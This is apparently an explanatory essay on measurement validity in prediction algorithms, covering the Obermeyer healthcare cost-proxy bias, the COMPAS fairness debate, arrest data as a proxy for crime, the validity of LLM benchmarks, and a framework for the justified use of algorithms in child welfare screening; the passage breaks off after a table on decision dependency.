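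Black patients made up 14.1% of those selected by the new total-cost model, compared with 17.7% of those selected by the commercial algorithm. The manufacturer had trained its algorithm on national data, whereas the researchers fitted theirs to this hospital's patients. Fitting a cost model to local data therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the disparity, and may have made it worse.

### What did the manufacturer and regulators do?

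The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their study. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

The two teams then kept the features and the training procedure but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The company therefore didn't need a new technique or new kinds of input to make a large difference. But the number of chronic conditions is probably close to the health part of the new target, so we would expect that measure to improve. The figure doesn't measure whether patients chosen with the index became healthier.

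The paper did not name the company, but Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, identifies it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth soon after the study came out. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they identified the product as Impact Pro and told the company to show that it wasn't discriminatory or stop using it.

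UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost," according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This was true, and nobody had disputed it. The company also said that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important.

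Doctors' knowledge of their patients did little to correct the scores at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score. The latter method would also have covered nearly twice as much chronic illness. Enrolment also depended on other things, such as which practice a patient attended, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment.

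Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected in Fierce Healthcare that the study covered how one medical centre used the tool, and that good practice often involves several kinds of information. The manufacturer's own national analysis shows that the gap between scores and illness wasn't limited to one centre. But it can't show how other hospitals used the scores, so her objection still applies to the findings about enrolment.

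### Did other organizations change their targets?

The researchers offered to help others remove bias from healthcare algorithms for free, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Two years later, in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They reported that the most common cause of bias they found was "label choice bias", a mismatch between the ideal target, which the algorithm should predict, and the actual target, which it does predict. The organizations were not a random sample, so this doesn't establish how common the problem is across healthcare.

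The playbook illustrates how people can use a model without knowing its target. In an imagined audit, the head of a health team describes an algorithm as a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to find out that it predicts next year's medical costs. After learning that the team uses the score to enrol people whose health is likely to get worse, the auditor concludes that the ideal target is health need. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues warn that routine accuracy checks can't reveal such a mismatch.

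Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that developers still described many cost predictions as "health risks" or "health needs" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He also expected the same problem to affect poorer, rural and less-educated patients, since anyone who needs care but can't get it will have misleadingly low costs. He didn't name the products still in use, so it's unclear from his testimony whether Optum had changed its own.

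### Don't diagnoses depend on access to care too?

The main alternative to cost, the number of active chronic conditions, has a similar weakness because it counts only the conditions doctors have diagnosed. If two people each have five conditions but doctors have found only four in the person who rarely visits a clinic, a model trained on diagnoses will learn to rank that person lower. This is a concern in the study because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, despite being sicker.

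If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in health at the same score is even larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, so underdiagnosis doesn't justify using cost as the target. Laboratory results partly address the problem, since a blood test measures how severe someone's diabetes is rather than whether a doctor has recorded it, but a hospital has results only for people who were tested.

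Diagnoses probably also measure need with less distortion than spending does. One appointment can be enough to record a condition, but the costs of treating it build up only if the patient keeps coming back. This advantage is somewhat smaller when only "active" conditions count, because a patient may need a recent visit for a condition to be considered active.

Access to care affects avoidable cost differently from total cost. Black patients in the study had nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients. Someone who can't get a regular appointment may end up in an emergency department, which raises avoidable cost while lowering spending on specialists. Poor access can therefore make a patient more likely to be selected under avoidable cost and less likely under total cost. That may be desirable for a programme that tries to prevent emergencies, but avoidable cost is still a distorted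 measure of illness.

None of the three targets measures need directly. A hospital could check the chronic-conditions model by examining a random sample of patients, including people who rarely see a doctor, and comparing their health with their scores. This would cost far less than examining everyone.

### Do the sickest patients benefit most?

A more basic objection is that need may be the wrong thing to predict. The programme is meant to improve people's health, and the sickest people aren't always the ones it can help. Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's hospital stays next year from 4 to 3.8, and another's from 2 to 1. The second patient would benefit five times as much, even though the first is in greater need.

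The quantity of interest would then be

benefit = outcome without the programme − outcome with the programme

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so no hospital has data on how much each patient benefited to use as a target. The CRISP-DM manual's catalogue example has the same problem, because predicting how much customers would buy didn't identify which customers a catalogue would persuade.

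Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a difficult problem of causal inference. They explain that health systems avoid it by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. Their experiments don't test this assumption, because they compared lists of patients from past records and did not enrol the people on each list to see whose health improved.

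However, the assumption is a problem for every target in the table, and total cost is no better supported than the others. A patient may be expensive because of a condition that extra appointments can't improve. The researchers argue that avoidable cost and chronic conditions are closer to what the programme can change. This is plausible because its nurses help people manage chronic conditions and stay out of hospital. A trial that randomly assigned places could estimate the average benefit for different kinds of patients, and a hospital could then use those estimates to choose people.

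Even with such a trial, some people would object to ranking patients by benefit alone. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues define a fair score by need, so two people with the same score should have the same basic needs. A patient with severe illness may have a strong claim to help even if someone healthier would gain more from it. A hospital could learn from the trial how much health it would give up by favouring the sickest, but not whether it should do so.

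### What if several targets are defensible?

When nobody can show that one target is right, two reasonable teams may choose different targets and so select different patients. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure how often this happens. Earlier research had described predictive multiplicity, in which models with nearly the same accuracy on one target still disagree about individuals. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared this disagreement with the kind that comes from changing the target. They kept the number of places fixed, since two models could otherwise differ just because one selects more people.

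They used an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential hospital records and designed to resemble them closely. They trained linear models on the same three targets, put the predictions on a common scale, and combined them:

combined score = *a* × predicted total cost + *b* × predicted avoidable cost + *c* × predicted chronic conditions

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* can't be negative and must add up to 1. Setting *a* to 1 and the others to 0 gives the total-cost model. Public agencies already use combinations of this kind. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which prioritizes homeless people for housing services, adds up a person's predicted chances of receiving inpatient mental health care, being booked into jail, and making at least four emergency visits within a year.

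Suppose there is one place and two patients. Ann scores 3 for total cost and 1 for chronic conditions, while Ben scores 1 and 3. If total cost has weight *a*, chronic conditions have weight 1 − *a*, and avoidable cost has no weight, Ann's combined score is 1 + 2*a* and Ben's is 3 − 2*a*. Ann gets the place if *a* is above one half and Ben gets it if *a* is below one half, although their medical records are the same in either case.

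Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would rank each patient highest and lowest, and counted a patient as ambiguous if some weights would select them and others wouldn't. Nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous. When the researchers instead held the target fixed and varied the model among those with nearly the best accuracy, a little over 1% of patients were ambiguous with chronic conditions as the target, and a little over 2% with total cost.

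The two sets of figures may not be comparable. The formula the researchers cite for a single target divides by the number of patients selected, while the one for several targets divides by the number of all patients. If they applied the formulas as cited, the real difference is larger than the difference between the percentages. Out of 10,000 patients, nearly 500 would be selected under some weights but not others.

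When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every combination of weights. This share was smaller when there were fewer places, so the choice of target has more effect on who gets in when places are scarce. A hospital could use the method to find the patients whose selection doesn't depend on the weights, and spend its doctors' time on the others.

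The share of Black patients also differed by more than ten percentage points between models, while the shares of costs and illnesses that the models captured differed by less than five. Watson-Daniels and colleagues then looked for the weighted combination that would select the most Black patients, which was 5% total cost, 0% avoidable cost and 95% chronic conditions. They describe it as a possible "best of both worlds" solution, but it is almost the same as using the chronic-conditions model alone.

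Combining targets can make more difference in other data. In an example the researchers constructed, a protected group consists mostly of middle-aged people, one target favours the young, and the other can favour the old. A weighted average of the two can select more middle-aged people than either target alone. But these people may not rank highest on either target, so a larger share for the group doesn't by itself show that places go to the people in greatest need.

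The amount of ambiguity depends on which targets a team considers reasonable. Watson-Daniels and colleagues include total cost, although Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown that it understates the needs of Black patients. Some patients therefore count as ambiguous because a flawed target and a better one give different results. A hospital could first discard any target that fails a comparison with patients' actual health, then measure how much the choice among the remaining targets changes who is selected.

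## What does a metric measure when people disagree about the concept?

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor target because few people disputed that the extra care should go to sick patients. Some concepts lack that agreement. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when people understand it in several ways that may conflict. Their main example is fairness, and they discuss the dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

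The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. The score is based on official records and an interview, which cover a defendant's criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The full formula isn't public. Broward County, Florida, has used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

### How well does an arrest stand in for a crime?

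No record lists everyone who commits a crime, so Northpointe used arrests. Jacobs and Wallach quote its documentation as defining recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's account of its 2016 investigation of the score, the company's guide for practitioners refers instead to a new "offense." A judge who goes by the guide could easily read a high score as a forecast of crime rather than arrest. The two differ because police arrest some innocent people and never catch many offenders.

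Researchers who check such tools often use only arrests for violent crimes, which they consider a less biased record. Police have less discretion over robbery arrests than over drug arrests, and the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this makes arrests for violent crimes a good proxy for violent offending.

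They used police reports from 16 states on about 3.5 million violent incidents between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the police had listed both as either Black or White. The reports include crimes that never led to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often police arrested the offender.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
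|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every type of offence, police arrested a larger share of White offenders than Black offenders, though the gaps for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made arrests in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If each area had 1,000 assaults and its police arrested both groups at the same rate, the combined figures would still show arrests of 48% of White offenders and 37% of Black offenders, because a larger share of the Black offenders were in Memphis.

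Location doesn't explain the whole gap. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounted for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery, and very slightly higher odds for assault. But the estimated effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, when the researchers gave more weight to particular kinds of cases. White offenders typically had higher estimated odds of arrest when the victim was White, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers therefore warn against treating any single estimate as the effect of race.

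They suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help find a suspect. The data can't separate these explanations, and they leave out crimes that nobody reported. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some agencies may have submitted only incidents with an arrest, which would exaggerate the differences between places.

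Even so, the variation is a serious problem for a risk score. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one assault. At the arrest rates above, the chance that police arrest them for it is about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A model trained on rearrests will tend to understate reoffending risk for the kinds of people more common in Memphis. It may also understate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Past arrests are usually among the model's features too, so the same distortion affects both the features and the target.

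Jacobs and Wallach argue that COMPAS, by relying on arrests, encodes racist policing and so produces racial disparities. But for violent crime, arrests in the 16 states missed a larger share of Black offenders than of White ones. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The general COMPAS score covers both violent and non-violent crime, and Florida wasn't among the 16 states, so although arrest is a faulty proxy, these findings can't show whether arrests in Broward County overstate or understate offending by Black people relative to White people overall.

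### Two ways for a score to be fair

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and looked up their later criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk and a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants, which are its false-positive rates for the two groups. Among people with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

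Northpointe answered that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White defendants whom COMPAS flagged were arrested again. Researchers call this property predictive parity. ProPublica had looked for equal error rates, which researchers call error-rate balance. It replied that such a score may serve judges well, who are the main customers, but that it looks very different to the defendants it wrongly flags.

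*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the journalists mistakenly included too many people who reoffended, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended but hardly changes the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Both sides could be right about their numbers, and no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both. An invented example shows why. Groups A and B each have 3,000 people, and police rearrest 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags are later rearrested, and the score fails to flag 30% of the people who are rearrested.

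| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 1,500 | 600 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| All flagged | 1,750 | 700 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 700 | 280 |
| All not rearrested | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 12% |

The score has predictive parity, but someone in group A who stays out of trouble is four times as likely to get a false flag. The general relationship is

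false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

where *p* is the group's rearrest rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and *m* is the share of rearrested people whom the score misses. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* is different, the false-positive rates must also be different, unless every flag is correct or the score flags nobody who is rearrested.

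Equal error rates also have a drawback. Suppose the developer gets both the false-positive rate and the share of missed people to 30% in each group. Then 70% of flagged people in group A are rearrested, but only 37% of those in group B. A judge who treats every flag the same way will be too harsh on flagged people in group B or too lenient on those in group A.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this conflict to explain the gaps that ProPublica had found. The gaps follow from applying a score with predictive parity to groups with different rearrest rates. But a score that is free of predictive bias in the statistical sense can still have a disparate impact if courts punish high-risk people more severely.

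### Is this a dispute about values?

Jacobs and Wallach think it is. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe had different understandings of fairness, not better and worse measures of the same one. One understanding requires that a score mean the same thing for everybody, and the other requires that errors be comparable across groups. Choosing between them means choosing which values to uphold, and Jacobs and Wallach object that presenting this choice as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most.

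They say the same of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. A formula can enforce this only after somebody decides what makes two defendants similar. Someone who thinks a hard childhood should count will disagree about that with someone who thinks only past crimes should count, however good the formula is.

The table partly supports their argument. Both sides could accept every number in it and still disagree about whether the score is fair, and more data wouldn't settle the question. But the numbers are based on arrests, so if arrests are a bad proxy for crime, both sides are relying on the wrong numbers.

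For example, suppose police catch everyone in group A who reoffends but miss 300 reoffenders in group B, 140 of whom the score had flagged. Then 560 of the 700 people flagged in group B reoffended, which is 80% instead of the recorded 60%. Group B's false-positive rate falls from 12% to 7%. The score no longer has predictive parity, and the gap in false-positive rates is wider than it seemed. People who hold either view of fairness therefore have a reason to want better records. Jacobs and Wallach wouldn't deny this, since they treat the use of arrests as a separate failure of validity. But it means that the COMPAS dispute wasn't purely about values.

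A false-positive rate can also be a poor measure of the unfairness that worried ProPublica. Suppose police arrest 1,500 more harmless people from group A, all of whom receive low scores and are never arrested again. The false-positive rate in group A drops from 47% to 23%, because the number of people who are not rearrested has doubled. But the same 700 people are still wrongly flagged, and the police have treated group A worse than before. Someone could therefore share ProPublica's concern about wrongly flagged defendants but disagree with how it measured the harm.

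Better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that even perfect records of crime would reflect how a society defines crime. A complete list of drug offences would show who had broken the law, but not whether the law was just or whether courts should detain people for breaking it.

### Would equal error rates make COMPAS just?

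In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still lock people up for crimes they might commit, using a score that defendants can hardly challenge. He thinks comparisons between groups have crowded out the question of whether this is wrong, though he doesn't insist that it is.

He argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, so treating it as a property of an algorithm is a category error. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The research he cites attributes this to judges in mostly White rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, a difference that an audit of the scores alone couldn't have found.

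Narayanan also describes how a narrow test of fairness can protect a tool that doesn't work. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether it predicts job performance. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass most bias audits. One product that rates video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

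He argues persuasively that equal error rates are not enough. His claim that definitions of fairness have "minimal relevance" to how much disparity a company should accept is harder to reconcile with his own examples, since he credits public scrutiny of discrimination with getting several tools changed or withdrawn, including a résumé screener at Amazon. He and his co-authors have also argued elsewhere that fairness metrics are useful as diagnostics that may reveal that a system discriminates. This view is an alternative to Jacobs and Wallach's. If the two COMPAS metrics are both evidence about whether the courts treat Black defendants unjustly, people can argue about which is better evidence, as they would about two tests for the same disease.

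### What could a measure of lead quality get wrong?

When people disagree about a concept, there may be nothing for a metric to measure. Passi and Barocas say that the quality of a sales lead is an artifact of how people define it. If so, it's hard to see how the credit-score cutoff in the car-finance project could have been a wrong measure of lead quality.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A tape measure is valid for measuring height because being taller causes a higher reading. Lead quality seems to fail both conditions, since it doesn't exist apart from what dealers and CarCorp want, and it doesn't cause anybody's credit score. On this strict view, the cutoff didn't measure lead quality at all.

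An advantage of this definition is that correlation alone can't make a test valid. Shoe size is correlated with reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't measure reading ability. The disadvantage is that the definition seems to exclude some useful scores. The Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and no single attribute has to cause all five.

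Messick's wider view, which counts the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, better accommodates a quality that exists partly because people measure it. But it also makes validity harder to determine, since someone has to judge whether the consequences are acceptable.

Jacobs and Wallach require only that a measure's makers say which meaning of the construct they have chosen. This is more practical than the rule of some researchers, who won't call a measure valid until everyone understands the construct the same way.

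That largely resolves the puzzle about leads. CarCorp's staff chose to define a good lead for a dealer as someone the dealer can finance. They could have chosen another definition, so this one is an artifact. But given that definition, whether a dealer can finance a particular person is a matter of fact. If someone with a score of 520 can't get a loan from any dealer, the cutoff has misclassified that person.

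But the stated definition must do more than describe the measure. If CarCorp had defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500, the cutoff would have been right by definition, and nobody could have learned anything by checking it. Northpointe could defend COMPAS in the same way by saying that the tool predicts arrests and that the company never claimed it predicts anything else. That wouldn't help a judge, who detains people to prevent crimes, not arrests. A check against Northpointe's own definition would miss this problem, but Messick's approach catches it because it considers how people use a score.

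It may also be hard to state an understanding in advance. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and that they discover what they prefer only by choosing between particular policies. A court might not know how it weighs wrongly flagging people against missing offenders until it sees how many of each error a score would produce. It could reasonably define fairness then, as long as it does so before anyone declares the score fair.

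### From a vague concept to a count

The same problem arises when people evaluate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They want to know whether these systems reason well or produce harmful text, but reasoning and harmfulness are abstract concepts and open to dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observed in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. A longer 2025 version, *Position*, by a group including Barocas and Jacobs, sets out the missing steps.

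It adapts a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is the explicit definition the evaluators adopt. The measurement instruments are the procedures they use to apply the definition, and the measurements are the results.

In the paper's main example, evaluators want to know how much of a system's output demeans social groups. They first have to choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then define what makes a text demeaning. Drawing on research in linguistics and psychology, they might list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the total number of times these patterns occur. Once they have this definition, they write instructions for counting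 the patterns and decide whether to hire linguists, crowdworkers or members of the groups concerned to do it.

This separation helps show which step a criticism applies to. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and better-trained annotators won't fix it. If two annotators count different numbers of animal comparisons in the same text, the instructions may be at fault. Wallach and colleagues expect that people without technical training, such as members of the groups concerned, will find it easier to argue about a written definition than about a finished classifier. That seems likely, though the paper doesn't test it.

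A step that looks technical can still contain a value judgment. For example, adding up the patterns counts two comparisons to an object as twice as bad as one comparison to a disease, and some members of the groups might strongly disagree. Wallach and colleagues also accept that evaluators will often revise their definition when it proves too expensive or difficult to apply, so the steps won't always happen in order.

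*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines three papers that used language models to grade the "fluency" of summaries and compared the grades with the same set of human ratings. The human raters had judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One paper gave the model this definition but muddled it by mentioning "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The papers also used different scales. If a model's grades differ from the human ratings, the model may have graded fluency badly, or it may have graded a different quality from the one the raters judged.

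### What do language-model benchmarks measure?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They used a language model to narrow 2,189 candidate papers to 522, and 29 experts then chose the final set and recorded how each benchmark defined and measured its concept.

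About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of these definitions to be contested, for example in benchmarks for "harmlessness", so roughly 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

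These figures are approximate. A second expert independently reviewed only 46 of the papers, and agreement between the two averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts could also differ on whether a definition is contested. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. But the results are consistent with Wallach and colleagues' complaint that researchers often skip or rush the definition.

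Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, to show how people can claim too much from a sound benchmark. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. But models do much worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a high score is weaker evidence when people cite GSM8K as a test of a different concept, logical reasoning in general.

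Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this using results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between models or gave unreliable results, and grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another, but those for different abilities often agreed as closely as those for the same ability. Benchmarks for safety concepts often disagreed even when they shared a label, and many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

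The researchers do not call these safety benchmarks invalid. Two benchmarks for bias may disagree because one of them is badly made, or because their designers understood bias differently and each measured it well. The correlations can't show which is true, and the designers' descriptions are often too vague to help. If each designer had stated a definition, a critic could at least check the benchmark against it.

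BBQ, a widely used test of bias, includes a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing what the text leaves out. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to their results on other bias benchmarks. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

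Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, gives the model a person's race, gender, age, education and other details and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model gets a worse fairness score if it predicts high incomes more often for one group than for another. Models that did well on knowledge benchmarks tended to do badly here, and Desai and colleagues suggest these models may have had more accurate information about how unequal incomes are. Whether that makes them biased depends on whether fair predictions should match people's actual incomes or give every group the same share of high incomes.

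## When is a prediction algorithm valid enough to justify its use?

Agencies often have to act before anyone has settled what a concept means. A county child welfare office receives reports of suspected abuse and neglect every day, and its call screeners must choose which ones to investigate. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, ask what would justify using a prediction algorithm for decisions like these. They propose three minimum conditions:

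- Validity: the model predicts what people think it predicts, and is accurate enough in real use as well as on its developers' data.
- Value alignment: the system fits the values of the people it affects and the people who work with it, such as fairness, privacy and transparency.
- Reliability: the results stay consistent over time, between users and under different conditions.

The conditions overlap, and Coston and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

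### Why validity comes first

Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for values such as fairness. They argue that if a model predicts the wrong thing, aligning it with people's values afterwards may be difficult or impossible, and some attempts may backfire.

Requiring equal false-positive rates could backfire at the hypothetical firm whose managers overlooked 20 good workers in group B. A model that correctly identifies all the good workers will appear to make 20 mistakes among the 70 people in that group who were labeled bad workers, a false-positive rate of 29%. In group A, where the labels are right, its rate is zero. The firm can make the rates equal by rejecting the 20 good workers.

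It is sometimes possible to correct for a poor target without replacing it. A hospital that knew costs understated Black patients' needs could lower the cutoff for those patients and reach more sick people while still predicting cost. But it would have to compare costs with health to learn how far costs understate needs, and by then it could probably choose a better target.

### How the framework differs from earlier ones

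Coston and colleagues cite Passi and Barocas to show that unsuitable algorithms often go wrong at the problem formulation stage, and that analysts' decisions there affect the fairness of the finished model. But Coston and colleagues define a valid model as one that closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. That definition is hard to apply to a project like CarCorp's, where the team changed its intended target when the data fell short, because a team has to commit to a target before anyone can say that the model misses it.

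Like Jacobs and Wallach's, their list of validity types includes face, content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. It omits hypothesis validity, covers consequences only as part of the general idea of construct validity, and puts the question about a model's longer-term effects under reliability. The framework adds internal and external validity, which come from research on experiments. Internal validity normally means that a study's claims hold within the study. For a prediction model, it means that the features have a defensible causal connection to the target. External validity normally means that a study's claims hold elsewhere, and for a prediction model it means that the model works for people, places and times outside its data.

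External validity is the more useful addition, because a county needs to know whether a model built on last year's reports will work on next year's.

### Attributes, target and population

Coston and colleagues group the common threats to validity into three misalignments.

Attribute misalignment occurs when a feature lacks a plausible connection to the target. Photographs of faces are misaligned with criminality, for example, because research has discredited the idea that criminals have a certain look. A feature need not cause the outcome directly. Race predicts deaths from COVID-19, plausibly because it affects access to healthcare. For the hotline, an earlier finding of neglect is a plausible risk factor, and regular care from a grandmother may protect a child.

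This test is fairly easy to pass. The number of earlier reports about a family is plausibly related to neglect, but it also depends on how closely neighbours and officials watch the family.

Target misalignment is the gap between what people want to predict and what the model predicts. Familiar examples are using costs as a proxy for illness and arrests as a proxy for crime. A target can also leave out a goal, which researchers call omitted payoff bias. For example, child welfare screeners want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Suppose one child has a 20% risk of immediate danger and a 10% risk of neglect, while another has risks of 10% and 60%. A model that predicts only immediate danger will rank the first child as higher risk, and evaluating it against the same target won't reveal that neglect was left out.

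Population misalignment arises when the people in the data differ from the people the model will score. One cause is selective labels, where the data include outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. Lenders observe defaults only among borrowers they approved, and child welfare agencies observe removals from home only after an investigation.

Suppose screeners receive 200 reports about families with no earlier record. They investigate 40 of them because the caller sounded especially worried, and 12 of those investigations end in removal. A model trained on the 40 estimates a 30% risk for such families. If investigating the other 160 would have led to only 8 removals, the true risk across all 200 is 10%. Testing the model on other investigated families won't reveal the error, because screeners chose those families in the same way.

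Selective labels can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues describe research on New York City's stop-and-frisk records in which a model's error rates were equal across groups among people police had stopped, but unequal among all residents. In consumer lending, disparities among approved applicants understated those among all applicants.

Agencies can sometimes correct for this. A lender has application forms from the people it refused, so it can estimate how the model would perform on everyone, provided the forms contain every factor that affected both approval and default. If they don't, the lender may be able to use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who gets approved but has no other effect on default. The chance assignment of applications to strict or lenient loan officers might work as one.

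Moving a model to a new place causes a similar problem. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of urban cases and 30% of rural ones. Its error rate is 14% in a county where 80% of cases are urban, and 26% in a county where 80% are rural. Developers can estimate the second rate from the first county's data by giving each rural case a weight of 4 and each urban case a weight of one quarter. This works only if rural families with the same recorded features have the same risks in both counties.

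Even a model used only in the county where it was trained is applied to future cases, which may differ from the past cases in its training data. Coston and colleagues imagine a state that begins to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, which brings in reports that nobody would have made before. Since no dataset matches its future use perfectly, they regard the degree of misalignment as the central question.

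### What would happen if nobody investigated?

Screeners need to know what will happen to a child if they take no action. But records show what happened after earlier screeners made their decisions, and some of those decisions helped. This effect of past decisions on the outcomes in the data is called decision dependency.

Let *X* be what the records contain about a family, and let *T* be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it didn't. Let *Y* be 1 if someone made a new report about the family within six months, and 0 otherwise. Write *Y*(0) for the outcome the family would have without an investigation and *Y*(1) for the outcome with one. Screeners need E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation for families with records like these. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], which mixes the two kinds of outcome:

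E[*Y* | *X*] = P(*T* = 1 | *X*) × E[*Y*(1) | *X*, *T* = 1] + P(*T* = 0 | *X*) × E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0]

The more often the agency investigated a kind of family, and the more effective its help was, the further the recorded rate falls below the risk those families would have faced without help. Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 families illustrate this effect.

| | New reports if nobody investigates | New reports in the records |
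|---|---|---|
| Group A (agency helped every family) | 40% | 10% |
| Group B (agency investigated no one) | 20% | 20% |

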